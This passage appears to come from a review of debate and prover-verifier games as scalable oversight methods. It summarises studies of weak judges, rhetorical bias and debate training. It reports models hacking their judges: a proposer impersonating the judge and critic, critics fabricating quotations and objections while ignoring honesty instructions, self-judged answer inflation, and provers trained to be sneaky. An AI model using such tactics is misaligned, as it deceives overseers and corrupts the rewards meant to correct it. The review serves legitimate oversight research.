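Based on these verdicts, the truth advantage in debate is about 3 with the model judge and about 7 with human judges. The added persuasiveness was informative by the joint-effort test, but some of the gain reflects ability, because the choice of language model affected persuasiveness more than the selection of drafts did.

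The mistakes in both studies suggest that more effort from the debaters would have been useful. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the debater with the right answer had left out important evidence from the story. Khan and colleagues also found that weak arguments on the correct side were the most common cause of error. Judges who could question the debaters between rounds were no more accurate than judges who only read the transcript.

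Hiding the text from the judge made this task unusually favourable to debate. A debater who quotes the decisive line tells the judge something it couldn't have learned otherwise, and the marked quotations stop the opponent from inventing a different story. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could read in full. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had little or no effect on those problems. The earlier gain may therefore have come more from supplying evidence than from exposing bad reasoning.

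### When the judge can read the whole problem

Elasky and colleagues looked for what makes debate succeed or fail on such problems. In their 2026 experiment, a strong model attempted 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. For each answer, a critic running on the same model stated whether it agreed and why. Both then made two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct.

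The judge's score is its macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for recognising correct answers and one for recognising wrong ones. Each is high only if the judge finds most answers of that kind and rarely applies the label by mistake. If 60.8% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because it never catches a wrong answer.

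| Debater / judge | Task | Debate's gain over open consultancy (points of macro-F1) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
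| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped three pairings and had no detectable effect on the other two, where the experiment could have missed gains of up to about 3 to 5 points. Simpler judge instructions halved the larger Qwen pairing's gain to 7.3 points, so Elasky and colleagues give the range as 7 to 16. In plain accuracy, the three gains were 10.9, 10.8 and 7.6 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers, seven to ten fewer per hundred verdicts, while it rejected about as many correct ones as before. This matters if the verdict becomes a training reward, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for producing it.

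Two conditions held for the three successful pairings and failed for the other two. First, the critic had to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge, when the judge saw only the answer. With gpt-oss, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and with the smaller Qwen models it was better by only 0.7 points. Second, the judge had to treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some of its own checking.

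Two of the programming debates illustrate the second condition. In one, the program had to reject requests for trees that can't exist. Without a critic, the larger Qwen judge tested little beyond the sample inputs and accepted the code. When a critic explained that the program's cut-off was too low, the judge traced the code on an impossible request and found that the program let it through. In the other debate, the critic warned that a program failed when the input was zero. The gpt-oss judge responded with a table in which the code handled zero as a special case. The code contained no such line, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

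Even the better judges may follow the critic more than the table suggests. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers report that the larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop is probably because the critic errs on harder questions, but the researchers suspect that the judge often accepts the critic's claims without checking them. The checking rates don't rule this out, because they cover only correct verdicts and come from a single AI reviewer whose ratings no person has spot-checked.

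A test with a stronger judge also suggests that the judge mainly relies on the critic's ability. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 under consultancy but barely changed under debate, from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's advantage therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. In all three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's view scored within three points of the critic.

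### Rebuttals and the choice of baseline

The rebuttals did not measurably improve the judge's accuracy. On the three successful pairings, the judge had mostly settled its view before the rebuttals and reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. With the smallest Qwen judge, the rebuttals switched 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but the error rate fell by only 0.2 percentage points. They also doubled the cost of judging an Opus puzzle, from $0.76 to $1.55. Rebuttals give both sides more room to argue, so this was a small test of more effort by both sides, with no clear gain in accuracy. Elasky and colleagues limit the finding to judging finished answers, since speeches that don't change a verdict might still be useful in training.

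How much debate appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. The researchers later added mathematics problems, which brought the total to eight pairings, and debate beat consultancy on five of them. But on mathematics, consultancy was worse than showing the judge the answer alone. With gpt-oss, macro-F1 was 0.750 for the answer alone, 0.682 after the proposer had defended it and 0.746 after a full debate. The proposer's speeches misled the judge, and the critic only brought the score back to about where it started. With the larger Qwen pairing, debate did improve on the answer alone, from 0.641 to 0.690.

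A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that its setup isn't adversarial debate, because the critic may agree with the proposer, and the researchers accept this. The paper's results therefore support asking for an independent second opinion, but don't show whether a critic who must win by attacking would do better or worse. The researchers also warn that five pairings can support a hypothesis but can't establish a law. Both conditions were unmet in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone.

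### Rhetoric that helps either side

A judge who doesn't check claims may respond to the way a debater presents them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this on 369 people. Each person read one of 68 AI-written dialogues about a detective story, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both sides had the same facts and could not invent others. In 64 of the dialogues, one side also used a technique aimed at a known bias:

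- **Anchoring:** changing where facts from the opening reappear, since people give too much weight to what they hear first.
- **Verbosity:** arguing at greater length, with an additional supporting reason.
- **Jargon:** using technical or legal language that adds no substance.
- **Fallacies:** using faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.

Together, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant alone. Liu and colleagues also rewrote each manipulated dialogue until it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and moved none the other way. The rhetoric they tested had therefore already swayed an AI judge, and ordinary wordiness or jargon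 might shift verdicts less. However, training a debater to win also selects for rhetoric that sways its judge.

The researchers gave the techniques to the truthful side as often as to the lying side. If the techniques help both sides equally, their effects cancel when both use them. For an otherwise undecided judge, a shift of 8.6 percentage points multiplies the odds by about 1.4. Suppose the truth advantage is 3, so the truthful side normally wins 75% of the time. It wins about 68% of the time if only the lying side uses the techniques, and about 81% if only the truthful side does. If both use them, the figure returns to 75%, and the judge has read a longer and more obscure debate without becoming more accurate.

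The study can't confirm that the effects would cancel. Its main analysis fits one shift to all the manipulated dialogues, which assumes that truthful and untruthful debaters gain equally, and both sides never used a technique in the same dialogue. The opponent's speeches also stayed the same as in the original version, so nobody pointed out the padding or the fallacy. A live opponent might have, and that may help judges resist the manipulation. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

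Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Kovařík and Carey would treat a gap like this as a sign that the debate isn't tracking the truth. But the study used only four stories and fixed the speaking order within each, so the two in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. Overall accuracy was close to chance. The researchers had picked the rival to be the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story most often thought guilty, so the truthful side had little natural advantage.

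### People and weaker models as judges

Debate did help people in a study of factual claims. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with a total of 507 participants. The claims concerned little-known developments in science and technology, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed, which made a related false claim more plausible. All participants chose between a true and a false claim, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. AI judges did the same. The table shows the AI judges' results when the researchers gave them no starting belief.

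| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy didn't help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the consultancy group started ten points higher than the debate group, so the difference in improvement is larger than the difference in final accuracy.

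The paper's title is too sweeping, since GPT-5.2 clearly improved. People gained more than the models, but most of the models were still far more accurate than people after the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that the facts were probably in the models' training data, so a debate could add little and could make them switch from right answers to wrong ones. People didn't have the facts, just as the judges in Khan and colleagues' study didn't have the story.

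To put the models in a similar position, the researchers instructed some of them to hold false general beliefs. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judges both to keep their assigned views and to revise them if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that kept its view may only have been following the first instruction.

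Combining judges helped people more than it helped models. Group votes that pooled individual human verdicts, weighted by confidence, were 45.8% accurate before the debate and 65.3% accurate after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion tended to favour the majority whether or not it was right. A lone dissenter abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models reversed this pattern, but those judges were also assigned different personalities, so the mix of models may not be the cause.

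### Debaters who believe what they argue

In all these experiments, the "dishonest" debater is the one defending a wrong answer, which it may believe. Irving and colleagues' central assumption is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and whether that holds could depend on what the debater believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with four models on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions. To find each model's view, they asked every question five times and then again in different words, and discarded questions that any model answered inconsistently. The models then argued both for and against their own views before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

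All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments without knowing which view the model held, it rated the ones that opposed the model's view as clearer and more relevant. The researchers suggest that arguing against one's beliefs may take more elaborate work, as lying does for people. If so, a judge who rewards polish could favour insincere arguments.

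The judge's own opinions may also explain the wins. In the simultaneous debates, Haiku chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time, regardless of which models argued or which side each defended. If models trained in similar ways share moral views, a debater arguing for its own belief is usually also arguing for the judge's. The questions had no correct answers, so the study couldn't measure accuracy. Even if sincerity does make a debater more persuasive, it would help just as much when the debater's belief is wrong.

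When the models could choose a side and were told that the judge disagreed with them, they often argued for the judge's side instead of the one they believed. Haiku also favoured whoever spoke second when the debaters took turns, while the detective-story readers showed the opposite pattern, so a designer can't correct for speaking order without testing the particular judge.

### Which judges and tasks benefit

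Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before using debate on a new kind of task. The overseer takes a small sample of questions with known answers and measures whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. If the critic has no advantage, more speeches are unlikely to help. Given the drop in the Qwen judge's recall, the overseer could also show the judge critiques known to be wrong and count how often it accepts them.

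Measuring a judge's accuracy requires a benchmark with reliable answers. In earlier experiments by Elasky and colleagues on a programming benchmark called BigCodeBench, judges accepted 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. The researchers blame ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, and their automated review found problems in 57% of the tasks. They then chose benchmarks with more reliable answers. This makes their measurements more trustworthy, but the favourable results therefore come from tasks where right and wrong are unusually clear.

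Across these studies, extra argument informed the judge most when it led to something the judge could confirm without trusting either side, such as a genuine quotation, an input that breaks a program or a grid that doesn't fit the rule. People may benefit from the same kind of evidence. Among the 242 detective-story readers who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, though careful readers may have been more likely both to look for physical evidence and to reach the right verdict.

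The judge must also lack something that the debaters can supply, and be able to use it. Claude Sonnet 4 could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had more room to lower its accuracy than to raise it, while gpt-oss-20B dismissed a valid objection for a made-up reason. Carro and colleagues report that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024, in which debate could lower accuracy if the judge was either much weaker than the debaters or the same model. People don't fit this pattern neatly, since they probably knew far less than Claude Opus 4.5 and still became more accurate. For AI judges, the most promising use of a limited budget is one good critique that the judge can test, and the money saved on rebuttals could pay for a better critic.

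## What debaters learn when they are trained to win

None of the debaters in the previous section had trained to persuade a particular judge. A debater that plays thousands of rounds before the same judge gets better at whatever has won before, whether that is finding errors or writing in capital letters. A critic that helps the judge at the start of training could therefore be useless or even harmful by the end.

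### One round of training

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, use a training loop typical of this research. One language model plays both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each role. It writes a solution and then a critique, reasoning in private each time. The judge reads the question, the solution and the critique, and casts its eight votes. As before, the proposer receives the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic receives 1 − r. Either role loses reward for breaking rules on length or format. The model trains on these rewards and moves on to new questions.

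A critique can score well because it is good or because the solution was poor. To separate the two, the algorithm holds one solution fixed and samples several critiques of it. If three critiques of the same solution score 0.125, 0.25 and 0.875, training makes the model more likely to write critiques like the third. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer to the question, so training reinforces the third critique equally whether the error it describes is real or made up.

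### Reading-comprehension debaters in 2024

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first clear gain in a judge's accuracy from training debaters, after earlier attempts had produced no significant gain. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small Llama model to debate QuALITY questions and, like earlier researchers, hid the story from the judge. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had first trained on human verdicts so that its confidence would match how often it was right. Over training, the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained with the same judge also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

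Debaters and consultants learned different habits. By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultants quoted less, and almost all the quotations in their second speeches repeated those in their first. The researchers then tested both with GPT-4o, a judge that had not been used in training. Debaters that did better with the original judge also did better with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the original judge's particular preferences.

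By the joint-effort test, the debaters' training was only slightly informative, and the task suits debate because the judge can't see the evidence. Rebuttal also contributed little to the gain. The judge was right 77% of the time after real debates and 75% of the time after reading speeches from two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. It was as accurate when each debater gave one speech, which left no room for replies, as when each gave two.

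### An opponent as a defence against judge hacking

Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent can stop a proposer from hacking the judge. Their debaters came from a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The task was competition mathematics, with no information hidden from the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of new problems itself. The proposer started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

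The study compared three protocols. In the first, the judge votes on the proposer's solution alone. In the second, a critic replies before the vote. In the third, the proposer also answers the critic. A further run rewarded the proposer for matching the known correct answer, to estimate the best result any judge could produce. The other runs used the correct answers only to measure progress.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
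|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first row and the third, but that is only two percentage points. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, which is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The last column matters more in practice, because a developer who lacks the correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks, and a method that someone has to stop at the right moment is then of little use.

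The researchers also tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, a score that reflects both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. The score fell steadily without an opponent but stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

The unopposed proposer's main trick was to write lines for the other participants. Solutions that impersonated the judge or the absent critic made up about 90% of its output by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all of it by 60%. One late example concerns a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. The boss adds nine numbered letters during the day, the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The right answer is 704, but the proposer answered 128 because it assumed that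 letter 9 would always be typed next. It overlooked that the boss might deliver letter 9 later in the afternoon, or that the secretary might have typed it already. The proposer also wrote that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would follow the logic, and added, "Easy win." The judge accepted the solution. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

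With an opponent present, the late solutions showed none of this, although they still skipped steps. The critic sometimes caught real errors, as the designers had hoped. In one problem, the proposer minimised an expression at a value that the variables can't reach. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that at this value an equation had one real solution instead of the three that the problem required. The judge worked through the algebra, confirmed the objection and rejected the answer.

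Competition without criticism didn't have this effect. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. The model learned to fool the judge faster than when the judge scored each solution on its own. This setup rewards the model for producing solutions that look right, but not for pointing out what is wrong with the competing solution.

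Another result suggests why hacking is hard to avoid. When the researchers cut the number of training problems to a fifth, the model trained on correct answers did noticeably worse on new problems than on old ones. The gap in reward between old and new problems was much smaller for a model trained on the judge's votes. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes across many questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each question. In the terms of the contest model, a trick takes effort to discover once and can then win on every question, while a correct solution takes effort every time. As training goes on, misleading the judge therefore comes to take less effort than solving the problem.

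### What the critics learned

The critics learned worse habits than the proposers. Early in training they often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end they rarely did. Some pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped. Others quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem about numbers meant real or complex ones. The default instructions told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another version told it to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, the critics behaved the same way under both.

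The reward explains this. Suppose that a solution is correct and that all eight votes go to the proposer if the critic says so. The honest critic earns nothing. A false objection that sways a single vote earns 0.125, and one that sways nobody costs nothing. An instruction to be honest can't hold out for long against that difference. The same pressure worked in the proposer's favour when Kenton and colleagues told it to give wrong answers. Early on it obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that it wrote in its solution that it was supposed to be wrong. Later it ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. (This is a mild test, since a model may drop an instruction more easily than a habit it has acquired through training.)

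These results depended on a cap of 50, 100 or 150 words on each critique. In preliminary runs without a cap, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favor whoever wrote more. Kenton and colleagues report in their plainer account of the work that accuracy collapsed in those runs. They now think that hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players. The drawback of the cap is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

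A critic that nearly always wins also leaves the proposer with little to learn from. The proposer improves only if correct solutions earn more than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, the average difference in reward is 0.5. If the critic cuts those figures to 4% and 2%, the difference is only 0.02. Chance alone moves the average of eight independent votes by about 0.06, so the proposer would be learning mostly from noise.

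Another experiment from 2026, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, stopped partway to that point. In it, Qwen models debated competition problems from the MATH dataset before a smaller Llama judge. The proposers' answers improved, and with this judge they improved more than they did without an opponent. But after about 50 training steps the judge's verdicts got sharply worse, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critics had learned to claim, in strong language, that every solution was incomplete or below the standard of a proof. With a stronger judge, the same change came more slowly. The answers kept improving because correct solutions still did better than wrong ones on average, as in the earlier example of the harsh critic. The published curves come from a single run of each protocol, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

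In the longer version of that debate, the critic spoke both second and last. Some critics learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, and then to denounce it in their final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Going last is an advantage even without this tactic. Kenton and colleagues point out that the critic can fit its attack to the proposer's solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any attack.

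In some runs, Kenton and colleagues let the proposer rebut the critic before the verdict. For these runs they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Critics facing this judge mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge often believed them. Adding a rebuttal made the verdicts more reliable and raised the proposer's accuracy almost to the level reached with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttals were often poorly reasoned, and many used capital letters and accusations. With the ordinary judge, the extra turn showed no benefit in preliminary runs.

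Kenton and colleagues tried two ways of rewarding the critic for honesty instead, both with a proposer that no longer changed. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The model could learn to recognise the truth but had trouble getting this judge to accept it, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or its initial judgments too hard to change. Both methods also require the correct answers. Allowing the two sides to draw, which doesn't require them, did no better in preliminary runs than having no critic.

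### Raising each side's effort separately

Both sides improve together during training, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the result. Arcadia Alignment separated their contributions by using best-of-N selection instead of training. For each question, the researchers drew 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, then 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker Qwen model scored each exchange by the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct.

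From this pool they could calculate what would happen at any level of effort. For example, they calculated a solution's average score when the critic submits the most damaging of ten critiques. They then selected the highest-scoring of n solutions and checked how often it was right. Varying the number of critiques and the number of solutions independently gives a grid, with the proposer's effort increasing along one side and the critic's along the other. Moving diagonally across the grid increases both, which is the closest anyone has come to testing joint effort directly, although the grid shows the accuracy of the selected answers and not of the judge's verdicts.

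The main experiment covered 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong: programming problems, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and theorems to prove in Lean, the proof-checking language. When the judge scored solutions without a critique, choosing among more of them raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles. It lowered accuracy on the programming problems because the judge favoured solutions that were persuasive but wrong. Giving the judge a single unselected critique per solution removed this effect and raised accuracy.

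Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques made no detectable further difference on any of the three tasks. Increasing the proposer's and critic's effort together gave about the same improvement as increasing the proposer's effort alone, so the critic's additional effort was, on average, neither informative nor misleading.

That average combines opposite effects. On five of the ten programming problems, the stronger critiques helped because they included an input on which the program failed. On another problem, even the best critic couldn't find such an input, and selecting its most persuasive critique made the result worse. The judge rewards critiques that appear to contain a counterexample, so whether extra effort informs or misleads the judge depends on whether the critic can find a real one.

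Even a winning counterexample can be partly wrong. One program used a made-up formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree. A weak critique tested a tree with a centre and two branches of length one, calculated 6 steps, and concluded that the formula, which also gives 6, was right in that case. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique used the same tree, said the answer was 4, and brought the judge's estimate down to zero. The true figure is 5, because the first step from the centre always reaches an end point and getting to the other end takes four more on average. The stronger critique had found an input that does break the program, but its arithmetic was wrong and the judge didn't correct it.

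The rebuttals raised accuracy on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. On the proofs, a proposer working alone also did better than debate when it could use as many words for private reasoning as the longest debate contained. On the other two tasks, debate did better.

In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers compared two ways of using extra critiques. The judge can score a solution against each critique and average the scores, or the critic can submit only the most damaging one. Averaging helped a great deal. Picking the most damaging critique added almost nothing beyond that, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Much of the benefit of having many critiques therefore seems to come from averaging out the judge's errors rather than from finding a more damaging critique.

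The null result on critics is weak evidence that critics needn't compete. The experiment cost about $500 a question, so it had to stay small, and its estimates get noisier as the selection gets stricter. It could easily have missed a modest gain. The debaters had no private reasoning, and the judge in the main experiment could answer only yes or no. Best-of-N also can't develop the reusable tricks that were the main danger in the training runs. Preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues suggest that critics do need to compete, since a critic that didn't train alongside the proposer worked no better than having no critic. The two results are compatible if a proposer needs many rounds to learn what a fixed critic misses, because choosing among ten or twenty drafts wouldn't give it enough practice.

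### More convincing without being more correct

Zhou measured how far judge hacking can go without an opposing debater. The experiment uses "self-play" in an unusual sense, to mean that a model judges its own answers. A small Qwen model wrote four answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, then marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the solutions. Training taught it to prefer answers like the ones it had accepted. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%.

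The wrong answers were shorter on average than before and no more emphatic. They were neatly laid out but wrong in the arithmetic, so a word limit like the one that restrained the Gemini critics would not have helped. Llama and Gemma models and a larger Qwen model, none of which had played any part in the training, also accepted more wrong answers than before. A rule that accepted an answer only if a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all agreed let through 44% of wrong answers before training and 65% after it. When Zhou trained the model against that three-judge rule, the figure reached 73%. Replacing the judge's verdicts with the correct answers, and changing nothing else, removed the inflation and raised accuracy slightly, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts rather than the training method.

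A short calculation shows how large the problem can get. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's acceptance rate then exceeds the true accuracy by

(1 − a)f − am.

The gap can never be more than 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy. In the main experiment a was about 0.2, which limited the gap to about 80 percentage points, and it reached 74. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, it was right 84% of the time and the gap was under 9 points. Hacking doesn't always occur when there is room for it. In a repetition with a Gemma model, it appeared in three of five runs.

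The judge could solve 93% of these problems when it worked alone, but it still accepted most of the wrong answers when it saw them first, even when told to recompute the result. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers. This procedure helps only when the judge can solve the problem. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) applied it to a task that the judge couldn't solve. The optimiser settled on the judge's own mistake, and the results were worse than without the procedure. The judge therefore still depends on someone else to point out the error on the questions where overseers most want help.

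### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Room for better answers | Judge | Limit on the critic | Answers | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, one critique | Ample | Weaker model | 50–150 words | Improved, then held | Mostly stable |
| MATH debates | Little until the researchers shortened the model's reasoning | Much weaker model | 768 tokens per turn | Improved | Rejected more correct answers |
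| Arcadia Alignment | Ample | Weaker model, one-word reply | At most ten drafts | Improved with a critic | Not the main measure |
| Zhou | Ample, because the model couldn't reason first | The same model | No critic | No change | Accepted more wrong answers |

The two experiments that trained debaters on mathematics had more similar results than their conclusions suggest. In both, adding an opponent led to better answers than a weak judge produced alone. The results differed on whether the judge's verdicts remained reliable.

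One likely reason is that many of the answers were already correct. Kenton and colleagues observe that the Qwen model had nearly mastered the MATH problems before training, so the researchers had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. A critic that sees mostly correct solutions has few real errors to report. If 90% of solutions are right, a critic that objects only to wrong ones can win at most 10% of the time, and any wins beyond that come from misleading the judge. Zhou's formula is consistent with this. If the judge rejects every answer, its acceptance rate is zero, which is below the true accuracy by a. The more accurate the proposer, the more room there is for spurious critiques and the less there is for persuasive wrong answers.

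The strength of the judge matters too. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge and changed nothing else, hacking came sooner and critics started fabricating. The third difference is how tightly critics were limited. The MATH debates allowed much longer critiques than the Gemini experiment did, and the longer version of those debates also gave the critic the last word. No experiment has yet varied all three factors with the same models, so nobody can say how much each contributes. In their review of this work, Carro and colleagues call debate a promising way to train models but treat the exploitation of judges as an unsolved problem.

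All of these schemes also assume that both sides are trying to win. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have begun to study cases where debaters instead hold back on some topics and training is slow to correct them.

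## Prover-verifier games: training a checker against a deceiver

The verifier in a prover-verifier game, unlike a frozen judge, trains on attempts to fool it, so a trick that works in one round becomes a training example in the next.

### The original game

In one task from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, the verifier had to say whether a ten-by-ten grid of red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign. It could look at only part of the grid, but the prover could see all of it and sent a message suggesting where to look. The verifier aimed to answer correctly, while the prover aimed to get a "yes" every time. The two therefore cooperated when there was a blue plus and competed when there wasn't.

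If the verifier assigns probability p to "yes", the prover's loss is always −ln p. The verifier's loss is −ln p when the right answer is "yes" and −ln(1 − p) when it is "no". Each player trains to minimize its own loss.

The verifier is *complete* if some prover can always convince it of a true "yes", and *sound* if no prover can ever convince it of a false one. A verifier that accepts everything is complete but not sound, and the reverse is true of one that rejects everything.

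After training, the prover pointed to the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise it pointed to the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it. The verifier may have been accurate only because it had learned to recognise some quirk in this prover's messages, so the researchers froze it, trained the prover further against it, and also searched directly for messages that would fool it. The verifier still rejected about 99% or more of false claims. Another verifier, trained with a prover that was always rewarded for correct verdicts, accepted every false claim.

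### Why the verifier has to move first

The player who moves first in this game commits to a strategy, and the other player can then respond to it. Suppose half the grids contain a blue plus and the prover moves first. If its messages make the verifier 90% sure of the right answer, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on the grids with a blue plus and 0.1 on the rest, and the prover's average loss is about 1.20. If its messages reveal nothing, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time, and the prover's loss is only 0.69. The prover therefore does best by revealing nothing. The researchers call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation that nobody can tell what is true.

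If the verifier moves first, it can commit to answering "yes" only when it finds a blue plus at the location the prover gives. The prover's best response is to give the correct location whenever the grid contains a blue plus. If the grid doesn't contain one, no message will get a "yes".

The verifier must also choose its strategy before it sees the question. Otherwise it could learn the answer to that question and ignore the prover. If both players choose at once, they can get stuck, with the verifier ignoring all messages and the prover having no reason to send useful ones. Of the eight orders of play the researchers compared, only the two in which the verifier moves first, before the question appears, guarantee that every equilibrium is complete and sound.

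In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed that this guarantee fails without the original paper's restrictions on strategies, such as the rule that the prover's message must not involve chance. They proposed protocols in which the verifier can question the prover over several turns. GPT-4o played the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier in a test on Python programs, half of which contained a subtle bug. The best protocols were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone.

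### Helpful and sneaky provers

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to language models from the GPT-4 family that solved grade-school math problems. In their version, completeness requires that the helpful prover's solutions be correct and that the verifier accept them. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution from any prover of the same type.

Each round begins with the verifier. It starts from its original weights and trains on solutions from the initial model and all earlier provers, half of them correct and half wrong. If it gives a correct solution the score V₁ and a wrong one V₂, its loss is

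ln(1 + e^(V₂ − V₁)),

plus a small term that keeps the scores near zero. The loss is 0.13 if the correct solution scores two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

The prover then trains against this verifier. A single model plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, and a prompt tells it which to be. It writes a batch of solutions for each problem. A solution that scores above the batch's average gets a reward equal to the difference if it suits the role, and a penalty of the same size if it doesn't. Any other solution gets a reward of −1.

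| Score relative to the average | Solution | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Wrong | −2 | +2 |
| +1 | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | Correct | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

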